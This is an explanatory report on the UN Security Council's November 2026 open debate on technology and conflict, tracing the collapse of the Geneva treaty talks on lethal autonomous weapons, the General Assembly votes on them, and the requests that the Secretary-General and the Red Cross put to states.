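# What states said at the UN Security Council's November 2026 debate on technology and conflict

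## What was the debate of 24 November 2026, and who convened it?

On 24 November 2026 the United Nations Security Council, the 15-state body responsible for international peace and security, held a high-level open debate titled "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change". An open debate is a public meeting at which states outside the Council may also speak. Latvia convened the debate as holder of the Council's presidency, which passes to another member each month. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, presided in person, according to the Chancery of the President of Latvia's *Valsts prezidents vada ANO Drošības padomes augsta līmeņa atklātās debates* (2026).

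The timing of the debate made lethal autonomous weapons, machines that select and attack targets without further human action, a prominent subject. A week earlier in Geneva, around 100 countries had pushed unsuccessfully for negotiations on a binding treaty about these weapons. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report from the day of the debate, listed that failure among its key facts. In *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*, Deeb (2026) reported for Syria's state news agency that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, both spoke about such weapons at the meeting.

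Still, the debate's theme was much wider than autonomous weapons, and its title included neither "weapons" nor "artificial intelligence". The UN News list also covered peacekeeping. A review of UN peace operations that Guterres issued in July 2026 made closing the technology gap a priority, and in 2021 the Council had recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeepers. Guterres spoke about disinformation and about AI as a help to mediators. A delegation could devote its whole speech to drones over a peacekeeping base and never mention a treaty, so a state's silence on autonomous weapons is weak evidence of its views on them.

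Latvia's debate was almost certainly held under the agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security", which the Council usually uses for thematic debates and which is broad enough to cover almost any topic. South Korea used it for a debate on AI in September 2025, and Greece used it for a debate on emerging technologies and maritime security on 29 October 2026. Latvia's ambassador thanked Greece at that debate for organising it (Pavļuta-Deslandes (2026), in *Statement at UN SC High-Level Open Debate*).

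### Why the presidency could pick the subject

Latvia held the Security Council presidency in November because the post rotates among members in English alphabetical order. Greece held it in October and Liberia followed in December. The president chairs all the Council's meetings and promotes its own priority issues, as Latvia's Foreign Ministry explained in *Latvia begins it's term at the UN Security Council*. Before the term began, the ministry had described November as an opportunity to set the Council's agenda.

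The presidency only partly sets the Council's agenda. Peacekeeping mandate renewals and regular briefings on particular conflicts fill much of any month, regardless of who presides. The presidency drafts the programme around them and adds one or two larger events on themes it cares about. The Permanent Mission of Latvia to the United Nations posted its programme for November on the 3rd. In *Three Perspectives on Latvia at the UNSC*, an account from the Baltic American advocacy group JBANC, the commentator Kļavinskis pointed out that the presidency would oblige Latvia to consider security matters around the world even-handedly, however much it wanted to talk about Ukraine.

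This was the first time Latvia had held the presidency. It first put itself forward for a Council seat in 2011, and in the 2025 election it won 178 votes from the 188 countries taking part, according to Baltic Takes' *“Time of empires is over,” says Latvia* (2026). Its two-year term began on 1 January 2026.

### Why Latvia chose technology alongside Ukraine

Latvian officials described their priorities for the month slightly differently, but all of them included technology. The headline of the Foreign Ministry's *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026) lists two priorities, Ukraine and "the challenges and opportunities of new technologies". Latvia's mission in New York put respect for international law ahead of both. Foreign Minister Baiba Braže, whom Baltic Takes quoted at length, began with international law, including Russia's war on Ukraine, then turned to technology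 and the inclusion of women in peace and security.

Braže argued for it by saying that AI, unmanned systems and robotics are quickly changing the security landscape and making conflicts more violent, while "existing international organisations cannot keep up". She wanted the Security Council and the General Assembly to take up the matter seriously. Independent observers have raised similar concerns. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* describes a Council that remains poorly connected to the technological systems shaping conflict, at a time when AI can make decisions to strike automated or opaque and can blur who is responsible for them. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, opens with the point that advances in AI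 and other technologies are reshaping conflict.

At South Korea's AI debate in September 2025, after Latvia had won its Council seat but before its term began, Braže told the chair that Latvia would "continue your work and bring this matter forward" (*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Latvia and Greece then set up an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security within the Council. The group first met on 18 November 2026, six days before the debate.

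Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, traced her country's priorities, including Ukraine, to its own struggle for independence from the Soviet Union, which she said had given it a keen understanding of sovereignty and territorial integrity (PassBlue, *Latvia Sheds Its Quiet Ways as a New Member*, 2026). Ukraine and technology overlap as priorities, since drones do much of the killing in that war. But Latvia hardly needed the presidency to get Ukraine discussed. By early November the Council had already held 16 official meetings on Ukraine in 2026, nearly all at the initiative of Latvia and its European allies (Miller, *Latvia takes over UN Security Council presidency*, 2026). A plausible reading is that Latvia could raise Ukraine in any month of its term, but could hold a large thematic debate with its own president in the chair only in November.

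### Who sits on the Council and who may speak

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. In 2026 they are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave at the end of December 2026, so a third of the members will be gone before any follow-up in the new year.

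At an open debate, the invited briefers normally speak first, then the Council's members, then everyone else who has asked to speak. Rule 37 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure lets it invite any UN member outside the Council to take part in a discussion without voting. Another rule covers people who don't represent a state, such as the president of the Red Cross. A chair who wants to speak for their own country gives a separate national statement, as Rinkēvičs did for Latvia (Rinkēvičs (2026), in *Valsts prezidenta Edgara Rinkēviča paziņojums Latvijas Republikas vārdā*).

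Many states can take part. At a November 2025 meeting with briefers on the Council's own procedures, 41 states participated under rule 37, according to Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea's AI debate ran so long that the Council had to break off and reconvene twice, and the United Nations' transcript of the later stages, *Open debate of the Security Council*, is labelled "Resumption 2". With so many speakers, each gets a few minutes to read a prepared text. Speakers seldom answer one another, and nobody negotiates. The resulting record of positions is useful for comparing states but a poor guide to what any of them would accept in a bargain.

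UN News did not include a count of speakers in its key facts for 24 November. The presidency calls a debate "high-level" when it hopes presidents and ministers will attend, but states don't have to send them. Latvia's head of state attended, while India, one of the participating states from outside the Council, spoke through its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish (Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026)).

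### The concept note

Before such a debate, the presidency usually circulates a concept note, a short paper giving the meeting's purpose and questions for speakers. South Korea's note for the September 2025 debate on AI is typical. Its ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General on 19 September, five days before the debate, as an annex to a letter, and asked for both to be circulated as a Council document (Cha (2025), in *Concept note for the Security Council high-level open debate*). The note opens with background on AI and the Council's role. The debate's stated aim was to let states exchange views on AI's role in international peace and security, with no commitment to produce anything.

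Latvia's concept note is harder to identify. UN News reported that AI and other new technologies now spread around the world within months, while earlier ones took decades, and it linked that claim to a UN document. The document may well be Latvia's note, but UN News did not identify it as such, and its key facts contain no questions for speakers. It is therefore unsafe to treat any state's speech as answering, or refusing to answer, a particular question from the chair.

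### What the Council can issue after a debate

An open debate can end without an outcome document, which is any text that records a result of the meeting. If there is one, its weight depends on who had to agree to it.

A resolution is the Council's strongest instrument and can bind every UN member. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, it needs nine votes in favour and, on any matter of substance, no vote against from a permanent member (a veto). A permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto, so one that dislikes a text but does not want to be blamed for blocking it can abstain and let it pass.

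The Council does not vote on a presidential statement. All 15 members must agree on the wording before the president reads it out in the Council's name. The statement is weaker than a resolution but in one respect harder to get, because any member can block it, Panama or Somalia as well as Russia or the United States. In September 2026 members were due to adopt the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over references to particular groups and new language on technology, according to an earlier UN News report in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

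The presidency can also write a summary on its own authority. Because this summary does not require anyone's consent, it does not commit anyone to its contents. The presidency could report that many speakers wanted a treaty, for example, but that would not make it the Council's position.

None of these would be a treaty on autonomous weapons. States have been discussing one in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The Council can encourage those talks. It can also try to impose duties of its own by resolution, but any of its five permanent members could veto that.

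### Autonomous weapons, military AI and human control

Speakers at such debates often switch between terms with very different meanings. Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, including for logistics and sorting intelligence reports. "Autonomous weapon" is a much narrower term for a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN texts call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and campaigners call them "killer robots".

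A targeting aid leaves the decision on each particular target to a person, while an autonomous weapon does not, though both may use identical code to recognise targets. Suppose an army is hunting for mobile rocket launchers. Software that marks a truck in drone video as a probable launcher and sends its location to an officer, who looks at the picture and decides whether to fire, is a targeting aid. If the army puts the same software on an armed drone that circles over a valley and dives on a truck matching its stored description of a launcher, the drone is an autonomous weapon, and nobody on the army's side knows beforehand which truck it will attack.

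A ban on the drone would not cover the targeting aid, which is the source of some of the worry. An officer who gets hundreds of suggestions a day and has a few seconds for each may not examine any of them, even though the officer formally makes every decision. According to Deeb, Spoljaric warned at the debate that AI decision-support systems could generate, on a large scale, targeting decisions that violate international humanitarian law. This existing law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm.

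Human control is the requirement that people make, or can override, decisions to use force. Almost any state can endorse a requirement that general. States disagree about how much control is enough and whether someone has to exercise it when a commander launches a drone or when the drone has found a target. They also disagree about which word to use. India called for human "oversight", according to Deccan Chronicle's headline. Read loosely, that could mean a person watches a screen and can intervene, even if the machine picked the target.

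## Why had the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons fallen short the week before?

The Geneva talks fell short because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, and Russia and the United States would not accept the mandate to negotiate binding rules that most other states wanted. After an all-night session that ended on Saturday 21 November 2026, three days before the Security Council's debate, the states settled for two more years of talks on an "instrument" that may or may not be binding.

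### What existing law requires and what a treaty would add

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law covers them as it covers every other weapon. For example, an army using a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers must be able to direct it at launchers and not at farm vehicles. The commander must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage before launch, and must take practical precautions, such as calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Most states have also joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges them to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they field it.

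All these duties fall on people. The commander remains responsible for making sure force is lawful, and nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law, as Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

There is little law on how much the commander has to know. Suppose the drone stays up for six hours. The valley is empty at launch, but by the fifth hour refugees are driving through it, and the commander's estimate of civilian harm is out of date. Existing law sets no maximum flight time or search area, and it leaves unclear whether someone has to be watching. If the drone hits a truck full of refugees, the state that launched it may be responsible, but convicting a person of a war crime usually requires proof of intent or knowledge, and the commander may have had neither.

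A treaty could settle such questions in advance. Løvold (2026) explained in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the CCW is a framework convention with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, and that rules on autonomous weapons would become the sixth. One of the existing protocols bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Without it, each army would have to decide for itself whether blinding enemy soldiers counts as unnecessary suffering.

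Opponents of a treaty prefer voluntary guidelines on how to apply existing law. Its general rules already outlaw the worst weapons and don't go out of date when the technology changes, but they also leave each army to judge whether its own control over a weapon is good enough.

### Prohibit some systems, restrict the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and allow the others under conditions, an approach diplomats call "two-tier".

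The prohibitions would cover weapons that nobody can use lawfully, for example because their users can't predict or limit what they will attack. This alone would add little, since such weapons are already illegal, but a treaty would make it harder for a state to deny that a particular weapon was one of them. The Red Cross would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. That would be new law, because soldiers are lawful targets and no existing rule bars machines from selecting them.

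The restrictions matter more for the weapons armies buy. Many warships carry guns that can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without waiting for an order, because a sailor would be too slow. Hardly anyone wants to ban these guns, because they fire at missiles over a small area, usually far from civilians, and the crew can switch them off. Restrictions would make such features mandatory by limiting what a weapon may target and where and for how long it may operate, and by requiring that a person can intervene. The circling drone might meet these requirements if it flew over a battlefield for twenty minutes, but not if it flew over a town for six hours.

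### How the expert group reached its draft text

CCW states agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons and later handed the subject to a group of government experts open to every member state. For years the group produced principles and reports but no draft rules. In November 2023 the states told it to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument by consensus, without specifying what kind. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that this was not a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and that a handful of major military powers had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block such a mandate.

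The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised after each session. The 2025 versions broadly followed the two-part approach, ruling out weapons that no one could use in line with humanitarian law and, for the others, calling for human judgement and control suited to the context, with limits on targets, duration and area. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, reports in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to start negotiating on the basis of this text.

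On 5 September 2026, a day after its final session was due to end, the group agreed on a text. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries accepted the text, which defines lethal autonomous weapons systems, and calls it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. An agreed definition has some value after so long, since states can't restrict a category of weapon until they know what belongs to it.

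States reached agreement only after US and Russian representatives had deleted or weakened provisions that had wide support, Løvold reported. A person familiar with the talks described the process to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". The 2025 drafts are therefore an unreliable guide to what the September text says on human control, prohibitions and restrictions. The text's legal status was also unclear, because a "set of elements" could form the basis of a treaty or a voluntary code.

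### What states proposed at the Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what to do with those elements. It had two main proposals to consider.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Both proposals were about whether to begin negotiating a treaty and when to finish, and neither spelled out what the protocol would prohibit.

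By the middle of the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). UN News probably based its figure of "around 100", used on the day of the Council debate, on this count. A clear majority backed Schialer's timetable, while only about a dozen states spoke in favour of the one-year deadline.

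### Who objected, and on what grounds

Russia's first objection was procedural. On the eve of the conference, diplomats expected it to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak (Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*), and on Monday it blocked the agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and that states spent the whole week in informal talks. Rauf put some of the blame on the EU, which he said many delegations saw as hypocritical for speaking forcefully about Ukraine and much less about Gaza.

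The United States objected to the substance. NPR reported that it proposed five more years of discussion aimed at voluntary guidelines. Both countries had already said they preferred such guidelines to a protocol.

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. This is a second-hand account from one side of a closed negotiation, so it is better evidence of these governments' general leanings than of their exact positions.

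A simpler explanation for the resistance is that the countries building these weapons don't want limits on them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop them, and the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. This probably explains much of the resistance, though it does not make the legal argument wrong.

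### How "negotiate a protocol" became "elaborate an instrument"

The most detailed account of the last two days is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). His newsletter comes from Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome, so it is unsurprising that he blames those two countries. But Rauf, who was speaking for himself, gave the same final wording and also said that Russia had insisted on the last cuts.

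By Thursday evening delegations had put all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which would have returned the group to its 2023 mandate. Under another bracketed sentence, the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

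On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what this meant, because the CCW is itself a framework and its protocols are supposed to supply the detailed rules. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

The majority kept making concessions through the night. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption. At about 2 a.m. the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with no mention of whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the draft by 3:30.

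The conference adopted an instruction to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The expert group is due to report in 2028. According to Stanciuc, the decision doesn't mention binding rules, though it doesn't exclude them.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half empty. Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. The wording gives some support to her positive view, since the 2023 mandate was only for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. So "dead end", the phrase in Deen's headline, is a little strong. But a voluntary code would fully satisfy the mandate, and the United States asked for one on the first day.

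### Why a majority could not get its way

The support of 98 of the CCW's 128 parties was not enough, because a decision fails if any one party objects.

Opponents of a treaty could get drafts weakened as well as block them, because they had less to lose if the talks ended. The expert group's mandate was due to expire in 2026, and the talks could not continue without a new decision. Supporters of a treaty would then have lost the one forum where they could press Russia and the United States on the subject, so each time Russia refused a draft, they had a reason to offer a weaker one. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, among the strongest advocates of binding rules, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

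Deciding by consensus also hides how many states are opposed. Once Russia has said no, a government that agrees with it can stay silent. Because Russia never gave way, nobody knows whether the UK or Japan would have blocked a treaty mandate or complained and then let it through.

The consensus rule will apply again, first when the experts elaborate the instrument and then when the CCW's members decide whether to adopt it as a protocol. The record is not encouraging. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is slightly unfair, because states adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, but it deals mostly with clearing up munitions after a war and not with which weapons armies may use.

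The argument for consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. A state that can block any rule it dislikes has little reason to leave, and it is more likely to follow a rule it has accepted. But a reluctant state can also protect itself by staying out of a CCW protocol, which binds only the states that join it. Russia could have let the others negotiate one without joining it.

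### How states voted in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes show the majority clearly. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all UN members, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The full Assembly votes again some weeks later. The resolutions are non-binding recommendations. The 2024 totals below come from Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, the 2025 total from Stop Killer Robots and the 2026 total from Løvold.

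| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Hold informal talks in New York |
| Full Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | The same |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Complete the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | "Advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

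Two of the Council's five permanent members, the United States and Russia, voted against the 2026 resolution, as did Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China, France, the United Kingdom and India did not, but Løvold named only the states that voted no, so each of those four may have voted in favour, abstained or missed the vote. For 2025, Stop Killer Robots gave only totals. The five votes against that year very likely came from the same five countries, but the totals don't show how the other four voted.

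Governments could vote for the New York resolution, which 163 countries supported and five opposed, without wanting a treaty. It called for negotiations on "an instrument", a term also used in the Geneva decision and broad enough to include voluntary guidelines. The UK, Japan, South Korea and Turkey all resisted binding rules in Geneva, if Politico's sources are right, yet none of them had voted no in New York three weeks earlier. The 98 states counted in Geneva are a better measure of support for binding rules there, although the CCW has only 128 parties. Løvold cited a wider tally of 130 countries that have signalled support for a treaty.

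### Should the negotiations leave the CCW?

If one state can block a treaty in the CCW indefinitely, the obvious remedy is to negotiate elsewhere, as states have done before. When CCW members could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and by the end of 2008 they had signed a treaty. This "Oslo Process" followed the example of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which states also concluded outside the CCW. The General Assembly could also convene negotiations and adopt a text by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

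States have already taken small steps in that direction. The 2024 resolution set up what Human Rights Watch (2024) called a new forum under UN auspices, and 96 states attended its consultations in New York in May 2025. But the 2025 resolution only encouraged "further exchanges" and did not order another round, which disappointed the campaigners.

Supporters of a move argue that it would save time and end the veto, so states could write strict rules without weakening them to get Russia's agreement. Delay matters because autonomous weapons are much easier to get than nuclear ones. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build some of them. Supporters also hope that a treaty would influence countries that refuse to join. The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, yet it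 largely stopped using them for decades.

However, the states that matter most would probably stay away. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. A ban among countries that weren't going to build autonomous weapons anyway would protect few civilians in Ukraine or Sudan. Compliance would also be harder to check than with mines, because a software update can remove the requirement that an officer approve a drone's strikes. Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, left the mine treaty in December 2025. A government that feels threatened enough to return to landmines may not want to give up autonomous drones.

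Løvold concluded on the morning the talks ended that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to do it elsewhere. Rauf expects them to wait for the results of the CCW talks in 2027 and 2028. If those talks produce nothing meaningful, he thinks an Oslo-style process will depend on whether the pro-treaty majority has the will to leave. Rauf's forecast seems likelier, because the treaty's supporters have just joined a consensus for two more years of talks in Geneva and would find it awkward to abandon them before they start.

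## What did the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross ask states to do?

At the debate on 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to urgently start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked them to ensure that humans remain responsible for decisions in war, including those made with the help of software.

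### One legal request and several moral claims

Guterres spoke about much besides weapons, but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported only one request from him for new law on weapons. He repeated his call for states to launch urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The Geneva conference had refused to do this the week before and agreed instead to work on an instrument that may not be binding.

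Guterres made a broader moral claim when he told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future," as quoted by Global Issues. He also called machines that choose targets and kill without human control morally repugnant and politically unacceptable, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BM Genel Sekreteri Guterres'ten ölümcül otonom silah sistemlerine yönelik düzenleme çağrısı*. On this view, it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that refusing a more accurate weapon would lead to more civilian deaths. A treaty based on Guterres's view would ban even very accurate machines from targeting people, while a treaty concerned only with accuracy would allow them if they passed a test.

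A government can accept the moral claims and still reject the treaty. For example, a defence ministry that thinks its commanders always control its drones can agree that killer robots have no place in the future, because it doesn't believe it owns any.

Guterres said that as long as nuclear weapons exist, only human beings should decide to use them. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the point in 2024. Guterres went further, calling the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems a recipe for catastrophe. Armies also use these systems to detect attacks. If AI wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president would still decide whether to retaliate, but with only minutes to do so and little other information.

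Guterres also wanted common baselines for frontier AI (the most capable systems), with shared testing methods and independent oversight. He argued that AI companies should answer for their products as makers of aircraft and medicines do. Moyo (2026) reported in *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* that Guterres had told the General Assembly in September that the main threat was a lack of accountability and oversight, not the technology itself. He pointed to two new UN initiatives for cooperation, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every country and an independent scientific panel. They are of limited use for controlling weapons, though, because the General Assembly restricted both to non-military AI when it created them in 2025.

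### The Council's "special duty"

Guterres told Council members that they have "a special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace and security. The UN Charter partly supports this. Article 24 gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, and Article 26 makes it responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, which it has never done. But neither article mentions technology or requires the Council to seek a treaty on autonomous weapons, so his "special duty" is better read as a political appeal than a statement of law.

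Guterres added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. That puts most of the responsibility on the United States and China, which both have a veto and are each other's main competitor. He described their competition as an uncontrolled race driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. He said that the rush for minerals and data centres' use of energy and water were already inflaming tensions between countries, while most states had little say in the technology.

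According to Anadolu Ajansı, he also saw a need for confidence-building measures, which help rivals avoid misreading each other without giving up any weapons. For example, a state might announce a military exercise in advance. With autonomous weapons, two neighbours might agree to tell each other at once if a software fault sends a drone across the border. Such measures don't require a treaty, so a state that opposes binding rules could still offer them.

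### AI for mediators and peacekeepers

Guterres said that AI, used responsibly, could help the UN's peacekeeping and political missions. According to Deeb, Guterres also saw a use for it in peace talks and mediation, where it could reach more of the population. For example, a mediator might use software to sort thousands of voice messages from villagers about a proposed ceasefire. But Guterres said that technology cannot replace the human relationships and trust on which peace depends, and that more information doesn't always lead to better decisions.

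His point about information applies to early warning, the use of data to spot coming violence. UN News listed early warning among the debate's themes (republished by allAfrica, 2026). In January 1994, three months before the genocide in Rwanda began, the commander of the UN force there cabled UN headquarters about arms caches and a possible plan to exterminate Tutsis. Headquarters told him not to raid the caches. Better software would hardly have helped, because the UN already had the warning.

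AI can also make a mediator's work harder. Guterres said that parties who can't agree on what is real can't agree on peace, and he warned of online attacks meant to silence women politicians and peacebuilders. He wanted technology companies to detect disinformation campaigns that incite violence, and he wanted people to meet in person to defuse tensions.

### From a ban in July to "prohibitions and restrictions" in November

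Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since at least 2018. In October 2023 he and Spoljaric jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others.

In July 2026 the Secretary-General returned to the simpler demand that lethal autonomous weapons be "banned by international law" (*UN secretary general says ‘killer robots’ must be stopped*, a news story reposted by IWB, 2026). He called them "morally repugnant", much as he would in November (Hale, 2026, *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*). He was in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on 6 July, where he also said that in justice, healthcare and policing "machines can inform, but humans must decide" (Global Issues, 2026, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*).

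His video message to the Geneva conference on 16 November was milder. He asked states to "move towards negotiating" a binding treaty that would regulate these weapons through clear prohibitions and restrictions, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*.

Taken literally, these are different requests. A ban on all autonomous weapons would cover a warship's automatic missile defences, while regulation would let navies keep them under conditions. But Guterres probably didn't change his mind between July and November. He and Spoljaric had already asked for "prohibitions and restrictions" when they renewed their joint appeal on 25 August, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). The weapons he condemns most strongly, those that kill without human control, are also the ones that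 a treaty of this kind would be most likely to prohibit.

The Council speech is not good evidence that Guterres returned to calling for a total ban either. Deeb wrote that he wanted an instrument "to prohibit" lethal autonomous weapons, but Xinhua and Anadolu Ajansı reported only that he wanted a binding instrument on them.

The timetable changed more. In 2023 Guterres wanted a finished treaty by 2026, and in November 2026 he was still asking for negotiations to begin. He asked the Council to "launch" them, which was firmer than the "move towards negotiating" he had used in Geneva, perhaps because the conference there could act only by consensus. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so it will be up to his successor to keep pressing for a treaty.

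### The limits the Red Cross wants

Spoljaric is the only other briefer Deeb named. She leads the ICRC, a neutral humanitarian organisation based in Geneva. The Geneva Conventions give it a formal role in protecting victims of war. Governments take its interpretations of humanitarian law seriously but are not bound by them.

Spoljaric (2026) argued in *ICRC president*, the statement the ICRC published, that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control". This covers much more than autonomous weapons. Software that recommends targets may not be a weapon, but it is a technology, and relying on it to plan a bombing campaign is arguably a method of war.

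She said that technology does not set limits on its own use in war, so governments have to set and enforce those limits. The ICRC had made the same argument a month earlier on its law blog, in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026). It follows that a government can't excuse an unlawful strike by blaming the software. Guterres similarly said that AI must not become a "convenient alibi" for escaping accountability.

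Spoljaric's warning about decision-support systems was mainly about scale, which would matter even if the software were as accurate as people. If analysts and software are each wrong about one target in twenty, analysts who find 20 targets a week will make about one mistake, while software that proposes 1,000 in the same week will make about 50.

Attackers can do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as the law requires, and still be wrong, so a mistake is not automatically a violation. But officers who get 1,000 suggestions instead of 20 will probably skip some feasible checks. A lack of time is a poor defence, because the army could add staff or approve fewer strikes.

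The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the Geneva conference had failed to agree to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", whereas the UN's disarmament chief had called the outcome a "significant achievement". Spoljaric had asked for a legally binding instrument in August too, as reported in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

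Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The treaty would also restrict other autonomous weapons, including by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

The reasons for treating people differently from tanks are legal and ethical. Soldiers are lawful targets, but an attacker must spare them once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A drone that targeted soldiers would have to recognise a surrender through smoke, or tell a wounded man from one taking cover. The ethical objection would remain even if engineers solved that problem. In their August appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line".

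Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for very similar bans shortly before the Geneva conference. He would prohibit weapons that target people "either by design or in practice", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). The words "in practice" could matter a lot, because a drone designed to hit cars will usually hit the people in them.

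Spoljaric urged the Council to act immediately because these capabilities could become widespread and much harder to control. She also said technology companies, like governments, have a responsibility to help make battlefields safer for civilians.

### What would count as an answer

We learn little about a state's position from a speech that only endorses human control. The table lists the main requests and what a state would have to say to clearly accept each one.

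| Request | Who made it | What a clear yes would include |
|---|---|---|
| Launch negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons | Guterres in the debate; the ICRC in its response to the Geneva result | The word "binding", and support for negotiating now. Support for "an instrument" is not enough |
| Keep humans in control of decisions to use force | Guterres and Spoljaric | Who must decide, and whether they do so at launch or when the weapon has found a target |
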